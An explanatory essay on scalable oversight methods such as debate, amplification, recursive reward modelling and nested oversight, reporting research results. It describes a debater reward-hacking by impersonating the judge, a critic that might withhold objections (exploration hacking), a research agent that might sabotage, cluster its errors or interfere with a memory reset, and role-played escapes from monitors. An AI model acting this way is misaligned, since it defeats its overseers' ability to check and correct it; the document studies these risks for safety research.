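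In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the researchers didn't update it during training. When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, which researchers call reward hacking. She learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob, and was doing so in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so Alice had in effect learned to get the judge to examine less of her solution.

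The accuracies at the best point in training were:

| What the reward came from | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful because developers can't tell when to stop training without correct answers to compare against. However, training with Bob used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on Alice, so she may have taken longer to exploit the judge partly because she was learning more slowly.

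Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably end in judge hacking. The limit makes Bob's silence weaker evidence that a solution is correct, because he may have noticed an error that he couldn't explain within it. His objections aren't very good evidence of errors either. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but he earned more reward whenever Alice earned less, so he learned to find fault with almost everything.

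Bob may also know more than he can convey to the judge. He learned to classify Alice's answers correctly when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. One difficulty is that Alice's answer may be right even if the judge finds a faulty step in her solution, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

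A third turn, in which Alice replies to Bob, made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With Alice's reply, training against the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as training against the standard judge without the reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability, but they didn't train the debaters.

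It's unclear whether Bob, the critic, needs training. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having models write many answers and favouring the ones the judge scored highest. On programming problems, doing this without a critic made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, and also selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main comparison and may not have selected answers strongly enough for a better critic to matter.

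### Learning when nobody reveals the answer

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies how well debaters can learn from verdicts alone. In its model, two debaters, Alice and Bob, face a series of yes-or-no questions. Alice answers each one, she and Bob argue, and the judge rules. The debaters see the ruling but never the correct answer. They don't know how the judge decides, only which kinds of judge are possible.

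The paper shows that Alice can win every debate while being wrong every time. In its example, the question is always the same and Alice has two arguments to choose from. If she uses the sound one, the judge rules for the correct answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the unsound one, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob gives. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and sticks with any pair that wins. A quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If Bob agrees with her, the judge rules for her wrong answer, so she keeps giving it. On average, over 1,000 rounds, she makes at least 250 mistakes but loses no more than 1.5 debates.

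Bob has no reason not to agree if his only aim is to limit his losses in the worst case. Against an Alice who is always right and always uses the sound argument, he loses every debate whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good. The paper's remedy is to count only the losses he could have avoided, called his regret. In this example, a Bob who always contradicts Alice has no regret, and she then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. For Alice, regret is just the number of debates she loses. In general,

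mistakes ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret.

Even so, debaters can learn better by cooperating than by opposing each other. In another example, Alice can give the right answer and still lose because she chose the wrong argument for it. Opposed debaters who minimise their regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that developers look into training with cooperating debaters. But its cooperating debaters already share the goal of being right, which debate training is supposed to produce.

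The paper defines a debate learning dimension for cooperating debaters who don't choose at random. This is the smallest limit they can guarantee on their number of mistakes. If it is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit. To calculate it, we consider every course the debates could take with some possible judge and count past mistakes as well as future ones, because the debaters never learn which of their earlier answers were wrong.

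These results assume that the judge always follows its own rule correctly. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a reliable judge. If an average of 100 verdicts are wrong, the debaters can't avoid making at least 150 mistakes on average. More generally, if the dimension is *d* and *k* verdicts are wrong, there are tasks on which the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d*. A learner that is shown the correct answers, except for *k* wrong ones, does much better. Its error rate can eventually fall to the rate at which the answers it sees are wrong.

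### From debate training to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The one that UK AISI sketches is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing strategy.
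2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

The claim that most of the agent's outputs are true rests mainly on the second step. Since nobody can check most of those outputs directly, UK AISI compares them with those of an imaginary process called M. M would work through every argument and counterargument and ask a judge, usually a model that simulates human judgement, to rule at the end of every path. The company has to show that the trained agent gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers would remain mostly true if they changed slightly. But M needs far too many rulings to be run in practice. In the earlier argument with 970,299 claims at the bottom, M would need a ruling on every claim, while a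 debate provides only one. Judges never read the rest, and the safety case relies on how they would have ruled.

A proof is supposed to connect the agent's answers to M's. UK AISI hoped prover-estimator debate would provide one, at least for stable arguments. Guan and Hou trained language models with that protocol in *When Debate Fails* and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

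Even a perfect imitation of M would be wrong if M is wrong. The judges in M see only the ends of the paths, so they could miss a word that changes its meaning between sub-claims, as "displacement" did in the iceberg debate. UK AISI notes that cross-examination guards against this but that prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

People also make mistakes. UK AISI expects random errors to average out over training and worries more about systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater could exploit. The learnability results are a reason for some caution about random errors too, although they describe worst cases. The company would also need evidence that the simulated judge agrees with people, including on questions no person has answered. UK AISI considers the possibility that this judge deliberately misrepresents human judgement to help the agent.

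The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which the models avoid trying strategies that training would reward. Bob might never raise a good objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. No judge would see the objection, and training would appear to have converged. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues paired each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training and found the win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training. This suggests that the debaters had stopped improving, but it doesn't show that no better strategy existed. One of UK AISI's proposed tests is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. UK AISI admits it doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking and calls this a major gap.

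To support the third claim, the company would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions while the agent is in use, and regularly retrain it on the results. DeepMind's plan to keep only Alice's first answer leaves this out, so its experiment doesn't test the claim. UK AISI proposes that the company hold several debates about each finished research paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each of ten debates independently, it would pass them all only 0.1% of the time. But if judges reliably miss the flaw, ten debates are hardly better than one.

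The fourth claim requires the stakes to be low. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the company wipes the agent's memory by resetting the data centre. UK AISI assumes that each of the agent's errors could be as harmful as possible and argues that sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. For example, in a run of 200 actions with an error rate ε of 1%, the agent would make two errors on average. If sabotage took ten bad actions and errors were independent, the chance of the agent making enough errors would be below one in 10,000.

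But the errors could cluster. Over 100 runs, an error rate of 1% allows 200 errors, enough for ten in each of twenty runs. The company therefore also needs evidence that the agent can't save its errors for particular runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to help, but UK AISI acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

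## Amplification and recursive oversight: verdicts built on earlier verdicts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks such as setting economic policy, where no person can do the work or judge it directly. A person answers a question by combining a model's answers to easier ones, and the model then trains on the combined answer. In debate, the judge rules on one disputed step and relies on an opponent to have looked for errors in the rest. Amplification has no opponent, so answers that nobody checked can become the basis for later ones.

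### Training a model on answers it helped to build

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. Amplification goes like this:

1. A person, H, splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design would serve more passengers, what each would cost, and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the model, X, answer the smaller questions.
3. H reads their answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
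4. X trains to give that answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. H repeats the process with other questions, now with the help of a slightly better X.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X to answer slightly harder questions. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces the answers X trains on.

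Suppose X tells H that the second design would cost £200 million less. H doesn't see how X reached that figure. In an earlier round, H may have split a similar question into construction and maintenance costs, but X trained only on the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues note that X may have learned a completely different way of reaching the answer. H can ask for a breakdown, but that also comes from X. H's main reason to trust the figure is that X has done well on easier questions. If X left out the tunnels, H has to reconsider the choice of design, and X has already trained on an answer that assumed there were no tunnels.

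Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles, with a short program in place of H. In one puzzle, 64 people sit in numbered seats, and a list gives, for each seat, the seat its occupant moves to next. H has to work out where the person from seat 5 will be after 16 moves. H asks X where seat 5 leads after 8 moves, and X answers 12. H then asks where seat 12 leads after 8 moves, and X answers 40. H answers 40, having seen only one of the fifteen stops along the way.

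X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems as neatly as the program split these puzzles.

In another puzzle, finding the shortest route through a network, H checks part of X's answers. H asks X for the first stop and looks up whether it is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H answers with a question mark. If it is, H asks X how far that stop is from the destination and adds one. H has then confirmed that the stop is next to the starting point, but has not checked whether it lies on the shortest route or whether X gave the right remaining distance.

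### Assistants that help to judge

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to evaluation. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate an AI agent's work, a model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the agent's rewards. This fails when people can't judge the work. In recursive reward modelling, the user first trains an agent, A₁, on work they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

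"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and comment on the prose. The user then rates a novel without having read it. Suppose that, according to the plot summary, the queen dies in a shipwreck, but in the novel she reappears three chapters later without explanation. The user has to withdraw the rating if it meant that the novel was good, but not if it meant only that a novel with the summarised plot would be good. Either way, the agent has received the same reward, which has taught it to leave holes in its plots.

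The user may also forget to ask about some aspect of the work. Leike and colleagues point out that training may then push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

With each new agent, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more to agents they already trust. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers rate their staff and are rated on how their teams perform. The comparison also helps in thinking about commitment, because a chief executive who signs the accounts is responsible for them without having checked the invoices.

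Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. If somebody could prove a limit on these mistakes, we could justify trusting the whole series with an argument like mathematical induction, in which the first agent is trustworthy and each trustworthy agent produces a trustworthy successor. It wouldn't be enough for each successor to be nearly as good, because if each agent were 95% as reliable as the last, the tenth would be only 63% as reliable as the first.

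### Text that a helper passes on unopened

The research organisation Ought studied whether many people who each work briefly on a small part of a problem could solve it together, an approach known as factored cognition. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a hypothetical setup in which workers have 15 minutes each to contribute to tasks such as reading a book and explaining why a character did something. No worker can read the whole book in that time, so the workers need a way to refer to text they haven't read.

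A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of text. A worker can open it or pass it on unopened. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* includes pointers in the first stage of a proposed system, which has to handle objects as large as books. Suppose a worker has to say why Anna leaves home in #book. The worker asks one helper which chapter describes Anna leaving and receives #chapter. The worker then asks another helper what reason Anna gives in #chapter, and learns that Anna was in debt. The worker can now answer without opening either pointer.

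The scope of a ruling on a pointer depends on what the worker says about the pointer. "#chapter describes Anna's departure" is a claim about what the text contains, and it may be true even if the narrator is lying. "What #chapter says is true" is a blind truth ascription, and it covers every claim in the chapter. The judge could read a numbered passage in the 2019 debate rules within seconds, but a pointer may stand for more text than any worker has time to read. Still, anybody can open a pointer later to find out what the worker endorsed, which isn't possible with a description such as "what the policeman said".

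This works only if the text stays the same. If somebody can edit #chapter, a worker who approved it on Monday might appear to have approved a sentence added on Tuesday, unless the pointer refers to a fixed version. Developers therefore have to decide what a pointer means. Ought (2018) reported that a member of its team had written internal documents on the semantics of pointers while building Affable, an app for factored cognition.

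### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried recursive oversight on a large scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can read a novel in one go, so the experiment now matters mainly for what it shows about evaluators who don't read the original.

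A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This repeated until one summary covered the whole book, which usually took three rounds. The model trained on sample summaries that people wrote and on people's judgments of which of two model summaries was better.

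The evaluators compared each summary only with the text the model had been summarising. At the bottom level this was a passage from the book, and at the top level it was two to eight summaries of at most 384 tokens each, rather than the whole book, which averaged over 100,000 words. This saved time because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

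It also meant that an evaluator could approve a false statement without making a mistake. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. An evaluator one level up would see a marriage proposal in the input, so it would mark a summary that mentioned a proposal as accurate and one that mentioned a dance as inaccurate. If the verdict means only that the summary matches its input, the evaluator is right. But a reader who takes it to mean that the summary matches the novel will wrongly believe that the man proposed marriage in that scene.

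Wu and colleagues would have preferred evaluators to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the book when something was confusing. They chose the simpler arrangement partly because their models could read only a little text at once. Their preferred arrangement would have committed evaluators to claims about the whole book, even though they still wouldn't have read most of it.

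For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote. Evaluators had been fairly satisfied with the model's work at each level, and the full summaries scored significantly lower than its work on any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated at each level.

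Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* gives his view that politics will be brutal, then mentions a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, and then turns to Middle East policy, without explaining who Laura is. Her connection to the story was presumably lost when summaries of shorter passages were themselves summarized.

Training the model on every level didn't help. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well, and the last model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug. They found that evaluators agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, and that more training on the original passages generally improved the ratings one level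 up.

The system kept all its intermediate summaries, so somebody who doubts the summary's account of the marriage proposal can trace it back to the passage and correct any mistake there. A model trained by amplification gives its answer directly, so it leaves no intermediate steps to trace.

### How errors add up

If a conclusion needs *n* sub-verdicts to be right, each is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, then the chance that all of them are right is *r*ⁿ:

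| Reliability of each sub-verdict | 10 needed | 100 needed | 1,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a hundred sub-verdicts to have a 95% chance of all being right, each can be wrong only about once in 1,950 cases. A conclusion is much more likely to be right if it would still hold with a few false sub-claims.

Adding levels quickly lowers the chance that every verdict is correct. If a verdict rests on ten others, and each of those rests on ten more, there are 111 verdicts. If each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is about 33%. With one more level there are 1,111 verdicts, and the chance falls to about one in 70,000.

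Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles. H and X together were slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X alone was on questions a level below, because several of X's answers had to be right at once. Suppose X reproduces H's answer correctly 99% of the time in the seating puzzle, and H needs two answers from the level below. X's accuracy would then be 99% for 2 moves, 97% for 4, 93% for 8, 86% for 16 and 73% for 32. In the experiment, accuracy on the easiest questions quickly approached 100%, so the harder questions could rely on those answers. Training also moved on to larger puzzles only after X matched at least 85% of the answers it was learning from. A city planning a transit system couldn't easily tell whether its model's cost estimates had become nearly perfect.

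The errors may not be independent. At one extreme, all hundred sub-verdicts come from a model with a single blind spot, which makes them all wrong together 1% of the time. Each is still 99% reliable, but all hundred are right 99% of the time. At the other extreme, exactly one sub-verdict is wrong every time, equally likely to be any of the hundred, so the whole set is never right. If half of each sub-verdict's 1% risk comes from a shared blind spot and the rest is independent, all hundred are right about 60% of the time.

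Shared errors therefore make it more likely that the whole argument is sound, but they are harder to catch. Suppose H gets three answers to each of the hundred questions and takes the majority. With independent errors, this raises the chance of getting all hundred right from 37% to 97%. If the three answers come from copies of one model that make the same mistakes, taking the majority doesn't help. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents to dampen errors, but this depends on the agents making different errors.

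### The author who admits to mistakes

The philosopher D. C. Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, yet writes in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. Both beliefs seem reasonable, but the statements in the book and the one in the preface can't all be true.

Some philosophers respond that the author should believe each statement without believing that they are all true, because reasonable beliefs can't always be combined into one reasonable belief. Others insist that anyone who believes two things must also believe that both are true. On this view, the author either has to give up a belief or was only being modest in the preface.

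The same question arises for a judge that has asserted a hundred sub-claims. It is already committed to all of them together, in the sense that if they aren't all true, at least one is false and the judge has to take back its verdict on that one. But being entitled to each claim doesn't entitle it to the combination. Like the author, the judge can say that it expects about one of its hundred verdicts to be wrong. It then keeps each verdict while warning people not to rely on all of them at once.

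The author can stop there because nothing in the book depends on its being free of mistakes. In recursive oversight, the next verdict may depend on all hundred earlier verdicts. On Cohen's account of acceptance, a judge that uses them all as premises has also accepted their conjunction. It can't reasonably present the conclusion as established while adding that one of the premises is probably false. It could say that this argument makes the conclusion at least 37% likely, but a system that passes only "yes" or "no" to the next level would lose that qualification.

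Often no single judge has given all hundred verdicts. In amplification, H may read ten answers, each of which rests on ten more that H never sees. Similarly, an encyclopaedia might have a hundred entries by a hundred specialists, each of whom vouches only for their own entry. An editor who announces that the whole encyclopaedia contains no errors is making a riskier claim than any of the specialists, probably after seeing less evidence.

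### Debate, amplification and circular support

In the discussion below Demski's post on judging debates, Christiano wrote that debate and amplification "seem equivalent" in the limit. He was comparing debate with HCH, an idealised form of amplification in which a person with, say, 15 minutes to answer a question can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. He gave two brief reasons, which we can spell out as follows:

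- *HCH can work out how the best debaters would play.* Each person considers a few possible statements and asks copies how the debate would go after each one.
- *A person with 15 minutes can judge a debate about what HCH would answer.* If Alice and Bob disagree about this, they can follow their disagreement down the tree until it is about one person's 15 minutes of work, which the judge can do.

Christiano added that the two training methods differ less from each other than versions of either one do.

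This is a claim about what unlimited copies and perfect debaters would answer. In an actual case, the overseers in amplification and debate have different evidence. Christiano and colleagues consider the largest conceptual difference to be that an independent copy of X answers the sub-questions in amplification, while a debater who is trying to win answers them in debate. A copy of X that estimates building costs has no reason to favour either transit design. But it also has no opponent who gains by finding a mistake in its estimate, so H can't treat the lack of an objection as evidence for the estimate.

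In 2020, researchers also discussed whether each method could expose circular support. One of them imagined a chain of three people who each see only the question put to them. The first is asked for 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100. The second asks the third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody to ask and guesses 150, which the other two pass on. The first person has no way of knowing that this answer rests on someone else's answer to the same question. A longer chain wouldn't help, because it would repeat the same two questions and end in the same guess.

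In a debate, every step of the argument is visible, so Bob can point out that Alice's argument for her sum has led back to the sum itself. The hope was that a circle too long to fit into the debate would lead to a stalemate rather than a win for Alice. One suggestion was to deduct part of a debater's score each time they continue the debate on a particular claim, and to have the judge distrust any claim the debaters don't agree on. A debater with a sound argument then loses points only until the debate reaches something the judge can settle, but a circular argument never reaches that point, so its debater keeps losing them.

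Circles can't arise in amplification if every question splits into strictly smaller ones. The third person could also have noticed the circle if the second had passed on the original question. And asking the same question again isn't always a mistake. In the network puzzle, H works out the first stop on a route partly by asking X the same question. H then gets a second suggestion, which may be a random neighbour of the starting point, and looks up whether both suggestions really are neighbours of that point. If they are, H keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. H can improve on X's last answer by adding information from the network, whereas the three people doing the sum only passed along a guess.

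### Overseers that approve their successors

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would hold. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini:

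- in Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy;
- in Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side despite the debaters' efforts to persuade it;
- in Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program;
- in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one they lose. They used the results to estimate how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, also measured in Elo points. They then multiplied the Guard's chances of winning at each stage, because oversight fails if the Guard loses even once.

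Adding stages makes each one easier for the Guard but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose the target model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and the game favours Guards by 400 points when both players are equally able. With a single stage, the Guard wins 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard has a 200-point advantage at each stage and wins each about 76% of the time, so it wins both about 58% of the time. The chance of winning every stage is 56% with three stages, 52% with four and 31% with ten.

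For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. But that is barely better than guessing, because a debate judge that tosses a coin is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The single-stage debates gave a more encouraging result. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability.

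Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from separate games, in which they simply instructed the models to be deceptive, rather than by running a whole chain of overseers. They warn that links between stages could make errors grow or shrink. Strictly, the chance of success at the second stage should be the chance given that the first succeeded. If one blind spot accounts for most failures at every stage, success at the first stage makes success at the second more likely, and multiplying the separate chances gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate is too high if the first Guard lets through a model with a small flaw that makes it a worse Guard.

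Approving an overseer commits people to more than approving an answer does. If the second model in a chain turns out to be untrustworthy, people lose their justification for relying on everything it approved, including the third model, even if that model is trustworthy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The difference is presumably greater with overseers, since rejecting a good one wastes time and money, while approving a bad one lets it test other models.

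A chain that usually works may still fail if people depend on new ones often enough. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which any failure means losing control of AI permanently. If each new chain fails with probability *p*, and people rely on a new one at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

With a 1% chance of failure and a new chain every month, that is 69 months, or a little under six years.
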